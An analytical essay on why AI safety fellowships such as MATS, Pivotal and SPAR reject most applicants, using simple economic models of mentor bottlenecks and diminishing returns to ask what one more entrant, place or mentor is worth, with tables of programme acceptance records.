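# What Oversubscribed AI Safety Fellowships Show About the Value of One More Entrant

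## How AI safety fellowships work and why their acceptance rates matter

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. An AI safety fellowship is a programme, usually paid, in which a newcomer does research under an experienced mentor. It lasts months rather than years and doesn't lead to a degree. Fellows come from physics, mathematics, software engineering, security and government, and several of the best-known programmes don't require experience in AI safety.

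These programmes reject most applicants, often 95% or more, yet the people who run them still describe their field as short of people. MATS, one of the most prominent programmes, advertised its latest round by calling AI risk one of the world's "most urgent and talent-constrained challenges". Both can be true, depending on what exactly is in short supply, but an acceptance rate is weak evidence about that.

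### What a fellow gets

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) hosts its fellows mainly in Berkeley and London. Its next round runs for twelve weeks from January 2027 and will pay each fellow $6,400 a month. Fellows also get a monthly budget for compute, the rented processing power used to run experiments on AI models, of up to $8,000 for non-technical work and $16,000 for technical work. Over the round, stipend and compute can total $43,200 for a policy fellow and $67,200 for a technical one. MATS also covers housing, meals, travel and a desk. The autumn 2026 round, which began on 28 September, lasts ten weeks and offers $5,000 a month, plus $8,000 a month for compute.

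Mentors' time is hard to buy because they are working researchers at AI companies, government institutes and nonprofits who fit fellows in around their own jobs. On its *Summer 2026* page, MATS announced 120 fellows and 100 mentors, and told fellows to expect at least an hour a week with their mentor. Some mentors give more, and two or three hours a week is not unusual at the Alignment Research Center, a small theory group in Berkeley. A research manager on the programme's staff also checks in regularly with fellows and helps when a project stalls.

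Fellows work forty hours a week, usually on one project that they choose with their mentor in the early weeks. They write a research plan and present a poster at a closing symposium. They can then apply for a funded extension of six to twelve months, which MATS grants based on the mentor's endorsement and a blind review of the plan and poster. About three-quarters of fellows continue into the extension, and MATS estimates that it makes up about 60% of fellows' time in the programme. Each place therefore takes more money and supervision than "ten to twelve weeks" suggests.

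### From form to offer

Applicants to the January 2027 round of MATS had until 6 September to complete a general form. They gave their background, two long written answers and the names of two referees, and took a twenty-minute reasoning test. They also chose one or more tracks, which are broad areas such as empirical research, theory, policy or biosecurity. Those who advanced on the empirical track then took one or two standardised assessments, covering coding and "research taste", roughly the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. The coding assessment takes three to five hours.

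Next, applicants choose streams. A stream is the project line of one mentor or mentoring team, and each stream selects its own fellows. Applicants may apply to as many streams as they like, and MATS likens the process to approaching PhD supervisors. During October and early November, mentors read applications, often hold interviews or set a trial task, and rank the people they would like to work with. Applicants submit rankings too. A matching process combines the two sets of rankings, and offers go out by mid-November. An applicant who scores well in the central tests therefore still needs a mentor who has room and wants to work with them.

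The selection process takes time for both applicants and programs. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), one applicant reports spending 22 hours on the MATS application: four on the general form, thirteen on questions from individual streams, two on a coding test and three on a mentor's trial task. The applicant did not receive an offer. MATS encourages unsuccessful applicants to try again and says it routinely accepts candidates who have applied many times.

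### Other kinds of programme

Several other programmes are also full-time and paid, including Pivotal. *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open (deadline May 3)* (Häberli, Tilman and colleagues, 2026) advertised nine weeks in London with an outside mentor, about 25 peers and a stipend of £6,000, or £8,000 for senior fellows. Strong projects can continue for up to six months.

Part-time remote programmes require a much smaller commitment from everyone involved. SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, pairs people with mentors for three months at five to twenty hours a week, so undergraduates and mid-career professionals can take part without leaving their studies or jobs. Its spring 2026 round listed more than 130 projects, and SPAR called it the largest round of any AI safety research fellowship to date. A programme can grow to that size more easily when it doesn't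 have to provide housing or office space.

AI companies run fellowships too, which they also use to hire. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, staff pitch projects that fit the company's research priorities, and fellows choose among them and work for four months with about $15,000 a month of compute. The University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* listing gives a stipend of $3,850 a week in the United States, more than two and a half times the MATS rate, although MATS also provides free housing and food. More than 200 people have been through the programme since early 2025, and Anthropic says that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts joined the company full time.

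OpenAI has a similar scheme, which it says runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Fellows work with company mentors, in Berkeley or remotely, and OpenAI expects each of them to produce a paper, benchmark or dataset. They receive credits for using the company's models but no access to its internal systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship*.

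### How low the rates are, and what they might mean

An acceptance rate is the number of offers divided by the number of applicants in one round. In summer 2026, MATS had 2,203 applicants, excluding duplicates, and made about 120 offers, a rate of 5.4%, according to *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an analysis of the programme's application data. Häberli and colleagues put Pivotal's rate at around 3% and those of comparable programmes at 1 to 5%. Part-time places are easier to get. The applicant with the 22-hour log gives a rate of about 18% for one SPAR cohort, with wide variation between projects. The *AI safety fieldbuilding* guide from 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, estimates that just over a thousand people worked full time on reducing AI risk in 2025, so the summer 2026 MATS round may have drawn more applicants than the field had full-time workers a year earlier.

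Some people conclude from such numbers that the field has enough newcomers, while others think newcomers are queuing because something is scarce at later stages, such as mentors, managers or jobs. A few ideas from economics, illustrated here with a town clinic, help to distinguish these views.

Average value is the total divided by the number of people. If ten doctors see 200 patients a day, the average is twenty each. Marginal value is what one more person adds to the total, so if an eleventh doctor brings the clinic to 205 patients, her marginal value is five. Returns diminish when each newcomer adds less than the last because others are already doing the most valuable work. A town's first doctor treats heart attacks, for example, while its tenth mostly sees sore throats. A bottleneck is a scarce input that stops more people from adding much. If the clinic has only ten consulting rooms,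 the eleventh doctor has to wait for a free one. The counterfactual is what would have happened otherwise. If the clinic would have hired someone equally good in her place, her taking the job made no difference to the patients.

A town's eleventh doctor can look useless because of a bottleneck, such as having no room to work in, or because of diminishing returns, when no serious illness is left to treat. Building another room would make her useful in the first case but not in the second.

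If AI safety has enough newcomers, most of the people whom fellowships reject would add little even with a good mentor, because others have already taken up the work they could do well. If supervision is the bottleneck, many of them could do useful research, but nobody has time to supervise it. MATS holds the second view, based on 23 interviews with employers and funders in late 2025 that pointed to a shortage of senior people able to supervise juniors. MATS trains juniors, so it has some reason to prefer that view. Still, programmes clearly reject some applicants for lack of places. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* describes a group of "near misses", people who would have fitted a programme that had no room for them. *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* points out that MATS mentors may rank any number of applicants while the size of the cohort limits the number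 of offers, so the process can produce near misses by design. Neither source establishes how many of the other rejected applicants belong in that group.

The same tension shows up in hiring. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 2026), a staff member at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving appealed for applicants and mentioned that the deadline had moved because too few people had applied. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that he had stopped passing such appeals on to friends because organisations plead for people, thousands of very smart ones apply, and the organisations want none of them. He was told, in part, that recent graduates can do the job well, but that a team can absorb only so many of them before it needs more experienced managers. A field can evidently be short of one kind of person while it turns away another, and a single acceptance rate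 for "AI safety" would hide that.

### What hangs on the answer

If AI safety has enough newcomers, a student choosing a field should look hard at problems where fewer people work, even less important ones. Ajeya Cotra (2025) reasoned this way in *Ajeya's Quick takes*, though not from acceptance rates. She put the risk of an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity or its prospects, at roughly 20 to 30% from AI and 1 to 3% from biology. She still suggested that a number of generalists, people whose strengths are operations, analysis or writing, should move to biosecurity "on the current margin", because it is more neglected and has plenty of straightforward work to do. One commenter objected that her comparison left out the value of making AI turn out well, beyond averting disaster, and another doubted that the biological risk was real. Cotra also explicitly excluded from her advice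 people well suited to machine-learning research, who make up much of the pool at a programme like MATS.

If the problem is a bottleneck, the student should ask whether she could get past it or one day help widen it. A few years learning to run a research team elsewhere might help the field more than a fourth round of fellowship applications. She should also ask who would take the place if she didn't. A popular fellowship has a waiting list, so a fellow who declines is usually replaced by someone nearly as good, and her own contribution is the difference between the two. lukeprog claims that grantmaking is different because when a strong candidate turns down an offer there, the result is often "just one fewer grantmaker".

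She also shouldn't read 5% as her own chance. *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?*, a guide from Pivotal, notes that applicants know things about themselves that the average does not reflect. One reader who had found the low rates discouraging agreed, but suspected that a minority of strong candidates have good odds and everyone else has close to none, in which case almost no applicant's chance is near 5%.

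A funder can pay for recruitment, fellowship places or mentors. 80,000 Hours argues for spending on growth because an hour of recruiting and training may lead to many hours of research by other people. That works only if the recruits find somewhere to do the research. With mentors in short supply, a new introductory course mostly adds applicants for the same places. Paying for more places helps where money is the constraint, but MATS had fewer than one and a quarter fellows per mentor in summer 2026, so funding many more stipends would soon require more mentors. The money would then be better spent on senior researchers' time, or on training people who could become mentors. If the field already has enough newcomers, the money should go to something other than these three options.

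The acceptance rate is a poor guide to need because the number of applicants and the number accepted can each change for unrelated reasons. Applications rise when applying gets easier or more attractive. In 2026, Pivotal shortened its main form to under an hour for most people and promised $1,000 to anyone who recommended a candidate it later accepted. MATS lets returning applicants reuse their earlier answers, and its monthly stipend rose by 28% between the autumn and winter rounds. Any of these changes could bring in more applications without altering how much useful work there is to do.

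The number of offers depends on budgets, office space and how many mentors agree to take part that season. Suppose a programme makes 120 offers to 2,200 applicants, an acceptance rate of 5.5%. If a shorter form doubles the applications, the rate falls to 2.7%. If a donor doubles the places instead, it rises to 10.9%. The field's need for one more researcher hasn't changed in either case. A flat rate can be just as uninformative. Pivotal went from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025, and someone replying to a reader under its guide guessed that rates across AI safety programmes had barely changed over about two years because places had grown along with interest.

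## What simple models say an acceptance rate can and cannot show

Four small models show how poorly an acceptance rate can indicate the value of one more applicant, place or mentor. Their figures are illustrative unless a source is named.

For each model, it helps to ask how much the field's output would change with one more applicant (with the same places and mentors), one more place (a stipend, a desk and compute for someone who has already applied), or one more mentor. An extra applicant can be worth nothing in the same model where an extra mentor is worth a great deal, though people tend to describe a lack of any of the three as a "talent shortage".

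### Extra applicants who could never get in

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a programme's 50 places, so its acceptance rate is 5%. An advert then brings in 1,000 more applicants, none of whom meet the hiring bar, the lowest standard the programme will accept. The programme picks the same 50 fellows, but its acceptance rate falls to 2.5%.

Nobody's value has changed. An extra place would still go to the 51st-best person in the original thousand, and an extra mentor would still choose from the same people. If 200 of the original applicants were good enough and the programme picked its fellows from them at random, each still has a one in four chance of getting in.

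Weak applicants can also accumulate without any advert. UCLA Anderson Review describes an economic model of recruiting in which unqualified people stay in the industry after a rejection and apply to the next company, so each employer gets more applicants than the number of new jobseekers would explain.

In this model an extra applicant adds no value and takes time to review. At twenty minutes each, another thousand applications take about 330 hours. Extra applicants may also do harm that is harder to see. *AI safety undervalues founders*, a post by a MATS director, argues that the field should grow much faster and can rely on later selection to keep standards up. A commenter objected that people who feel unfairly shut out will learn to game the selection, which makes every later round less reliable. The director replied that MATS had raised its bar with each programme and felt little pressure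 from rejected applicants to lower it. Both argued from experience of selecting people, and neither had data on this point.

### Extra applicants as good as the rest

Now suppose the second thousand applicants are as good as the first, and that ability follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). If the programme ranks everyone perfectly and admits the top 5%, the last person admitted is 1.64 standard deviations above the average applicant. The average fellow is 2.06 standard deviations above, which is the height of the curve at the cutoff divided by the share admitted (0.103 / 0.05).

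If the number of applicants doubles and the number of places stays at 50, the cutoff rises to 1.96 and the average to 2.34. Doubling the applicants again lowers the acceptance rate to 1.25% but raises the average by only about 0.25.

At a 5% acceptance rate, one more applicant has a one in twenty chance of getting in, and if she does, she is on average 0.42 standard deviations better than the person she displaces. Her expected contribution is therefore about 0.021 standard deviations. If the pool doubles and the rate falls to 2.5%, that drops to about 0.009. An extra place goes to the person at the cutoff, who is 1.64 standard deviations above the mean at the 5% rate and 1.96 above it at 2.5%. So as the acceptance rate falls, the next applicant becomes less valuable and the next place becomes more valuable. A rate of 2.5% may mean that the field has plenty of applicants, but not that it has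 plenty of places.

Real programmes can't rank people perfectly, and errors shrink all these gains. Suppose the selection score has a correlation of 0.5 with true ability, where 1 would be perfect and 0 useless. (A later section covers data on how accurate selection really is.) The average fellow is then only 1.03 standard deviations above the average applicant. Doubling the pool lifts that to 1.17, a gain of 0.14 instead of the 0.28 under perfect ranking. With a correlation of 0.3, the gain would be about 0.08. Many good applicants also miss out. At a correlation of 0.5, only about twelve of the fifty most able get a place.

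The gains are larger when the distribution has a heavier upper tail, meaning that a few people are far better than everyone else. Incomes and academic citations follow this pattern and are often described by a log-normal distribution. Suppose the median applicant would produce one unit of work under such a distribution, and an applicant one standard deviation higher on the log scale would produce 2.7. With perfect ranking, fellows from the top 5% average 8.6 units. Doubling the pool raises that average to 11.1, and doubling it again raises it to 14.1, so each doubling adds more as the acceptance rate falls.

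The shape of the ability distribution also affects how replaceable a strong candidate is. 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) simulated random applicant pools in a spreadsheet. When ability was normally distributed, the gap between the best and second-best applicant shrank as the pool grew and levelled off at around 0.3 standard deviations. When it was log-normally distributed, the gap widened, so the best applicant was harder to replace in a larger pool. Adding errors to the employer's assessments seemed to shrink the effects in both cases.

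That result is about hiring one person, but fellowships take dozens. In the same log-normal model, the gap between the tenth and eleventh applicants was only a twentieth of the gap between the top two. The 50th and 51st would be closer still, so if the last fellow admitted dropped out, the next applicant could take her place with almost no loss to the cohort. Replacing an average fellow would lose more. In the log-normal example above, she produces 8.6 units and the next person on the list about 5.2, so the cohort would lose about 40% of her output.

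Nobody knows which distribution of output fits AI safety fellows. 80,000 Hours was very unsure even about jobs in general. It had seen evidence that output is roughly normally distributed in complex work such as medicine, and suspected a heavy tail in academic research, although citation counts probably exaggerate the differences. It also noted that people who would be terrible at a job or could get a more senior one seldom apply. Their absence removes both ends of the distribution and would make the leading applicants more alike than the model assumes.

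### When mentors run short

In the models so far, more places would always have led to more research. Suppose instead that 2,000 people apply to a programme with 25 mentors, who can each supervise four fellows. The programme then has 100 places and again accepts 5% of applicants. Suppose too that hundreds of the applicants would do equally good work with a mentor but would make little progress without one.

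Another junior applicant now adds nothing, because she is either rejected or displaces someone just as good. Another stipend also adds nothing, because nobody has time to supervise the person who receives it. Another mentor adds four fellows, although the acceptance rate rises only from 5% to 5.2%.

Four fellows per mentor is more than MATS has. In winter 2023–24, it had 63 fellows and 20 mentors, or a little over three fellows per mentor. By summer 2026, it had five times as many mentors but not quite twice as many fellows, though it may have changed whom it counts as a mentor. At the newer ratio, adding one mentor would add roughly one fellow.

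The number of places can grow if some fellows later become mentors. Suppose 5% of each year's fellows start mentoring three years later, each mentor takes four fellows a year, and no mentor leaves. If the first cohort is year zero, the programme still has 25 mentors in year two, then 30 in year three, 40 in year five and about 81 in year ten, enough for more than 320 fellows a year.

An extra fellow therefore has a delayed value beyond her own research, because she might become a mentor. If mentors serve for ten years, each supervises forty people, so a 5% chance of becoming one adds two future places on average. But when a programme is full, another applicant only changes who gets in. That increases the expected supply of mentors only if she is more likely to become one than the person she displaces. If her chance is 15% and the other person's is 5%, choosing her adds four future places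 on average. A programme in this position might do well to prefer a likely mentor to a slightly better researcher.

Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, described a similar constraint among employers in a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. He said that once a fast-growing organisation reaches a certain size, the main question is whether a candidate is good enough to justify the extra management. He believed that one person on Anthropic's alignment science team had 18 people reporting to them.

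Kidd also reported that applications to MATS were growing by 40% to 70% a year, while the field as a whole grew by about 25%. If places grew at 25% and applications at 50%, the acceptance rate would halve in just under four years. A shortage of mentors could explain that fall, but so could a large increase in weak applicants.

Some of the evidence from MATS doesn't fit well with a simple mentor shortage. Kidd said that applications to be a mentor were also growing by about 50% a year. In the comments under *AI safety undervalues founders*, its author reports that MATS accepted only 27% of prospective mentors for its winter 2026 programme, down from all of them in summer 2022. So plenty of people are willing to mentor. Either most of them fall short of what MATS wants, in which case good supervision could still be scarce, or something else, such as money or desks, limits how many it can use.

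The model also assumes that every place is equally useful. One critic in the same comments claims that MATS has replaced almost all the mentors who worked on the real technical problems with people working on easy, useless ones. If so, adding a mentor may make room for four more fellows but lead to very little progress.

When MATS accepted about 15% of applicants, Kidd already described mentors as scarce and wrote that many of the people it rejected were very proficient researchers or engineers with no better option. The acceptance rate has since fallen by about two-thirds, to 5%, and his diagnosis is much the same. He may have been right both times, but he first reached that diagnosis without a rate as low as 5%.

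### When the best projects are taken

Diminishing returns could limit what newcomers add even if there were more than enough mentors. The usual model makes total value proportional to the natural logarithm of headcount, V = a ln N, so the next person adds about a/N. Someone who adds one unit of value to a field of 1,000 people would add half a unit to a field of 2,000 and a quarter of a unit to a field of 4,000. Each doubling of the field adds the same amount of value but needs twice as many new people as the doubling before.

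This formula does not include the acceptance rate, so in a field of a given size the next researcher would add the same amount whether a programme accepted 5% of its applicants or 50%.

Owen Cotton-Barratt explains why returns might be logarithmic in an essay on what he calls the "law of logarithmic returns". He treats a field as a collection of separate problems. He assumes that their difficulty varies smoothly over several orders of magnitude, that hard problems are no more valuable on average than easy ones, and that no single problem dwarfs the rest. Researchers who start with the easiest might solve ten problems that take a month each, then ten that take ten months each, then ten that take a hundred. Each batch is worth about the same but takes ten times as much work as the one before, so total value grows roughly with the logarithm of total work.

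The result doesn't depend much on researchers knowing which problems are easy. Cotton-Barratt also tried a case where they work on 100 equally valuable problems at once, each 5% harder than the last. Going from 1,000 units of effort to 2,000 cut the marginal value by a factor of about 1.4, while logarithmic returns would give 2. With 200 problems, the factor was 1.9. He expects the logarithmic approximation to be worst at the beginning and end of a field.

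In a companion essay, Cotton-Barratt cites drug approvals in the United States as evidence. They rose roughly linearly while research spending grew exponentially. He also cites Roland Wagner-Döbler, who found that the number of first-rate contributors to a field grows with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, and with the square root in young ones. Cotton-Barratt isn't sure that counting first-rate contributors is a good way to measure progress. Still, AI safety is a small field, so the square root may be the better guess, and under it the return from each added person falls much more slowly.

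Funders have also used different curves. According to *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility*, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, treats the returns to its grants as logarithmic by default, but it used a curve with more slowly diminishing returns for GiveWell, which recommends charities. All these curves belong to one family, in which the value of the next person (or dollar) is proportional to N raised to the power −η. Returns diminish faster when η is larger.

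| Curve | η | Value of the next person after the field doubles | After it grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | 1 | 50% | 10% |
| Square root | 0.5 | 71% | 32% |
| Open Philanthropy's curve for GiveWell | 0.375 | 77% | 42% |
| No diminishing returns | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The choice of curve matters a lot for planning rapid growth. The MATS director's post discusses making the field 10 to 100 times larger in eight years. After a tenfold expansion, the next entrant would be worth about a third as much as an entrant today on the square-root curve, but only a tenth as much on the logarithmic one.

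Much of the advice to work on neglected problems, meaning those that attract few people or little money, also assumes logarithmic returns. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* accepts that assumption for the sake of argument and still finds the advice shaky. In its model, a cause with resources r produces (p + u) ln r, where p is the importance and tractability that an outsider can see and u is the part hidden from her. One more unit of resources is worth (p + u)/r. If two causes look equally important to her, and one has 1,000 people while the other has 100, the smaller seems ten times better to join. But people may have joined the larger one because they knew something she doesn't, which would mean a higher u. If everyone else shared her values and knew all the facts, they would spread themselves out until the next person was worth the same in every cause that had anyone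 in it, and she couldn't use size to choose among those causes.

The essay also argues that returns to charitable work may not always diminish. A firm that gets more efficient as it grows can undercut its rivals and expand until the advantage runs out, so firms in competitive markets usually end up with constant or diminishing returns. Competition doesn't make research fields expand in this way, so a field with increasing returns could stay small because donors never notice them.

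A commenter replied that research does get harder across many technologies. The essay's author answered that such findings are about percentage growth. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, but each researcher adds about 58,000 times as many transistors a year. AI safety has no agreed unit of progress, so it's hard to know whether to look for percentage gains or absolute ones.

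Economists separate two effects that the logarithm runs together. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) sets out a standard equation for technological progress:

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θA^(−β)I^λ

A is the level of technology, I is the amount of research effort, and θ is a constant. β describes how much harder further percentage gains become as technology advances. λ describes how much faster progress goes when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, but if λ is 0.5, doubling them raises it by only 41%. λ matters most to someone deciding whether to join this year. But a shortage of either mentors or good projects would lower λ, so even a precise estimate wouldn't show which shortage was responsible.

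*Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* makes the more basic objection that low-hanging-fruit models largely assume their conclusion. If projects vary enormously in promise and people do the best ones first, returns have to diminish. The open questions are whether AI safety projects vary that much and whether anyone can identify the best ones in advance.

People in the field have argued both sides. The comments under *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* compare AI safety with physics just after relativity, when, in a line credited to Paul Dirac, "second-rate physicists could do first-rate work". The post's author agreed that more talent of the same kind has diminishing returns, but thought that people with different backgrounds multiply the value of each other's work. The MATS director answers the worry that good ideas are scarce by listing eight research agendas that could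 absorb more people. The list is evidence that there is work to do, but it doesn't show how much the tenth or hundredth extra person on each agenda would add.

### Telling the two explanations apart

A mentor shortage can produce the same acceptance rate as diminishing returns. We can illustrate this with a hypothetical field of 1,000 people and a programme with 2,000 applicants for 100 places, measuring value in multiples of what a fellow costs.

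If mentors are scarce, each supervised fellow might be worth 3 however large the field gets, but 25 mentors can supervise only 100 fellows. If good projects are scarce, mentors might be plentiful and total value might follow 1,100 ln N, where N is the number of people in the field. The next person is worth 1.1 when the field has 1,000 people and 1.0 when it has 1,100, so a sensible funder stops at 1,100, having also added 100 fellows. The acceptance rate is 5% in both cases, but a donor should act quite differently in each.

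| What the donor adds | If mentors are scarce | If good projects are scarce |
|---|---|---|
| One typical applicant | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| One funded place | Nothing, without a mentor | About 1, which only covers its cost |
| One mentor | Four fellows worth 12, at a cost of 4 | Room for four fellows who aren't worth funding |

The most direct test is to add good mentors and see how the extra fellows do. Their work should be about as valuable as everyone else's if supervision was the constraint, but less valuable, even under equally good mentors, if good projects are running out. However, a bigger cohort also includes lower-ranked applicants. In the normal model with perfect ranking, expanding from the top 5% to the top 10% adds people who average 1.45 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.06 for the original group. A fair test would therefore compare the extra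 fellows with earlier ones who had similar selection scores.

A programme could also give each mentor a fifth fellow without hiring more mentors. If a mentor can supervise only four fellows well, all five should do worse work and total output should barely rise. If the field instead has only diminishing returns, the value of each fellow's work should barely change, since adding 25 people to a field of 1,100 would lower the value of the next person by only about 2%.

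Some rejected applicants find good supervision elsewhere, and they can be compared with fellows who had similar scores. If their work is as useful as the fellows' work, the programme was probably short of places or mentors. If they are just as capable but end up repeating other people's experiments, good projects are probably scarce. Researchers would need to judge how useful the work is, because someone can get a job or publish a paper in a crowded area without adding much.

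Asking mentors what project they would give another fellow if a colleague handled all the supervision could also help show whether mentors or good projects are scarce. If mentors are scarce, most would have a project waiting that is about as good as those already under way. If good projects are scarce, they would struggle to think of one, or offer one they had passed over before. A shortage of supervisors should also raise salaries for people who can manage researchers relative to salaries for juniors, whereas a shortage of good projects gives employers less reason to pay either group more.

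Both explanations can also be true at once, which makes one successful expansion hard to interpret. Suppose value grows with the logarithm of the field's size, but the field is stuck at 1,000 people because it has too few mentors. Adding the first new mentors would look like a great success. If the field then found enough mentors to take in all 2,000 applicants, it would have 3,000 people, and the last to join would add a third as much value as the first. A programme that expands should therefore keep measuring what its newest fellows add, because the early results would overstate the value of later entrants.

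## Programme records: applications and places since 2022

MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, when it first opened applications to everyone. In summer 2026 it made offers to 126 of its 2,203 applicants, or 5.7%, according to *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, an analysis of its selection data.

It's harder to say whether acceptance rates were still falling in 2026. A MATS director said the summer 2025 programme accepted 4.3% of first-stage applicants, or about 7% of those who completed every stage. The 2026 rate is about a third higher than the first figure but almost a fifth lower than the second.

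### Five rounds of MATS applications

A companion analysis, *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, counts what it calls completed applications for five rounds.

| Round | Completed applications | Change from previous round | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 1,184 | | |
| Winter 2024–25 | 878 | −26% | |
| Summer 2025 | 1,454 | +66% | +23% |
| Winter 2026 | 1,296 | −11% | +48% |
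| Summer 2026 | 2,210 | +71% | +52% |

Applications dropped in both winters, perhaps because students are more available in summer, so consecutive rounds are a poor guide to the trend. From summer 2024 to summer 2026, applications grew by 87%, or about 37% a year. That is slightly below the 40% to 70% a year that Ryan Kidd of MATS reported.

Even the 52% rise in the last year may not be entirely real. If 7% of the 1,454 completed applications in summer 2025 led to offers, MATS made about 102 offers. If those were 4.3% of first-stage applicants, roughly 2,370 people entered the first stage. The table therefore leaves out some 900 people who either gave up or were rejected before the last stage.

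The 2026 figure seems to leave out far fewer people. Of the 2,210 "completed" applications, seven were duplicates and the other 2,203 entered the first stage. Only 804 of those applicants applied to individual streams, so most never had the chance to complete every stage. It is therefore probably fairer to compare 2,203 with 2,370, which would mean applications fell by about 7% and the acceptance rate rose. However, MATS reorganised its selection between the two rounds, so neither comparison is exact.

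Using a third denominator, the 804 people who reached the streams in summer 2026, gives a very different offer rate of 15.7%.

The only source for the winter 2026 acceptance rate is the applicant who logged 22 hours on the MATS application and had heard that the rate was 8%. That would mean about 104 offers from the 1,296 completed applications, close to the estimate for summer 2025. If the 8% figure is right, the rate did not fall between those two rounds.

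Between summer 2022 and winter 2026, MATS's acceptance rate for mentors fell from 100% to 27%. That is a factor of 3.7, almost as large as the drop for applicants, whose acceptance rate fell by a factor of roughly four.

MATS also seems to have moved from two rounds a year to three. Applications for its summer 2026 round closed on 18 January, an autumn round is under way until 4 December, and applications for winter 2027 closed before the autumn fellows had started. With 120 places in each round, a third round would raise the annual total from 240 to 360. If each round still drew as many applicants as before, the acceptance rate per round would stay the same despite that growth.

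### Where the recent MATS figures come from

The counts for these five rounds come from the same website as *MATS fellow selection*, which brings together 31 analyses and is dated 10 May 2026. Its main pages don't name an author. The site is on pages.dev, a hosting service anyone can use, not on MATS's domain, and MATS doesn't appear to have publicly claimed it.

Judging by the contents, the author seems to work for MATS or with its permission. The author analyses application records, mentors' evaluations of fellows and a survey of alumni, recommends changes to the next selection round, and describes removing personal details and fixing a fault in the code that loads the data. Some of the numbers are also consistent with other sources. MATS announced 120 fellows for summer 2026, and the estimate of 102 offers for summer 2025 fits the director's remark that SPAR's latest intake of about 300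 was roughly three times the size of MATS's.

The tables are more reliable than the summaries beneath them. In the applicant-pool analysis, the summary describes a growing share of applicants with bachelor's degrees and a modest fall in the share with doctorates, but in the table the bachelor's share falls from 44% in summer 2024 to 35% in winter 2026, while the doctoral share rises from 20% to 28%. The doctoral share then drops to 8% in summer 2026, but that round's percentages add up to only 75%, so a quarter of applicants are missing from the breakdown. The drop probably reflects a data problem rather than a sudden loss of interest among people with doctorates.

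The stage-by-stage analysis has similar errors. According to its summary, applicants interested in theory or compute infrastructure had higher success rates at most stages than those on the empirical track. In the table, theory applicants did better at only one stage and compute applicants at none. The summary also gives about 30% as the share of stream applicants who were ranked by at least one mentor, but the counts are 189 out of 804, or 23.5%.

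### Other programmes

Few other fellowships publish both applications and places, so the table below combines fellowships' own statements with second-hand figures. Several of the second-hand figures come from *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*, a guide for people planning a sequence of fellowships. The sign ≈ marks numbers calculated from the others.

| Programme and round | Applications | Places | Rate | What the rate counts, and who gives it |
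|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pivotal, 2024 | Unknown | 15 | Unknown | |
| Pivotal, 2025 | ≈1,100 | 38 | About 3.5% | Denominator unstated; Pivotal's estimate of its usual rate |
| Pivotal, summer 2026 | ≈830 | About 25 | About 3% | Denominator unstated; Pivotal's typical rate |
| SPAR, autumn 2025 | ≈1,700 | About 300 | 18–20% | People, who can each apply to several projects; one applicant and the *Roadmap* |
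| SPAR, spring 2026 | Unknown | Probably over 400 | Unknown | |
| Anthropic Fellows, autumn 2025 | Over 2,000 | 32 | At most 1.6% | All applications; the *Roadmap* |
| ERA, 2025–26 | Unknown | Unknown | About 1% | First-stage applications; one applicant's recollection |
| Future Impact Group (FIG), recent | Unknown | Unknown | Under 2% | Denominator unstated; a commenter familiar with it |
| Apart Fellowship, recent | Unknown | Unknown | ≈2–8% | Hackathon entries; the *Roadmap* |

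Comparable figures are hard to find for three well-known programmes: Astra, which the Constellation research centre runs in Berkeley; LASR Labs in London; and the fellowships at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The *Roadmap* estimates that full-time, paid, on-site fellowships accept 3 to 10% of applicants, but its author didn't have exact rates for each programme.

The rates in the table don't all measure the same thing. At ERA, a paid in-person fellowship, the applicant with the 22-hour log recalled that about 20% of applicants reached the second round, 3% reached the final and 1% got an offer, which would mean about one in three finalists got an offer. Applicants to Apart start with a three-day hackathon. Between 5 and 20% of entries lead to a place in a follow-up studio, and 40% of studio participants go on to the fellowship. Counting only studio participants would make Apart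 look like one of the easiest programmes to enter.

SPAR's acceptance rate looks high partly because it counts people rather than project applications. If each of its roughly 1,700 applicants in autumn 2025 had applied to five projects, about 8,500 applications would have competed for 300 places, and only 3.5% would have succeeded. Popular projects were much more competitive than the overall rate suggests. One received 249 applications that autumn, according to SPAR's *Advice for applying*. SPAR ran roughly 90 projects and accepted three or four people per project on average. If this one took four, it accepted 1.6% of its applicants, which equals the upper limit for Anthropic's acceptance rate.

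### Have places kept up with interest?

The guess made under Pivotal's guide, that acceptance rates had barely changed in about two years, is hard to test because no programme in the table has two rates that were calculated in the same way and are about two years apart.

Pivotal's record is compatible with the guess. Its places grew two and a half times between 2024 and 2025, so applications must have grown just as fast if the acceptance rate held steady. Its later estimates of that rate, 3.5% in late 2025 and 3% in spring 2026, are too rough to show a change. Without a rate for 2024, we also can't tell whether the rate changed during Pivotal's fastest growth.

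FIG counts against the guess, because the commenter who puts its acceptance rate below 2% remembers it as fairly easy for newcomers to enter in 2023. SPAR and Anthropic have added places. SPAR's spring 2026 round was about 50% larger than the one before. Anthropic planned to take 10 to 15 people in its first round, according to a Longterm Wiki summary, and took 32 in autumn 2025. Only one acceptance rate is available for each programme, so it's unclear whether those places kept pace with demand.

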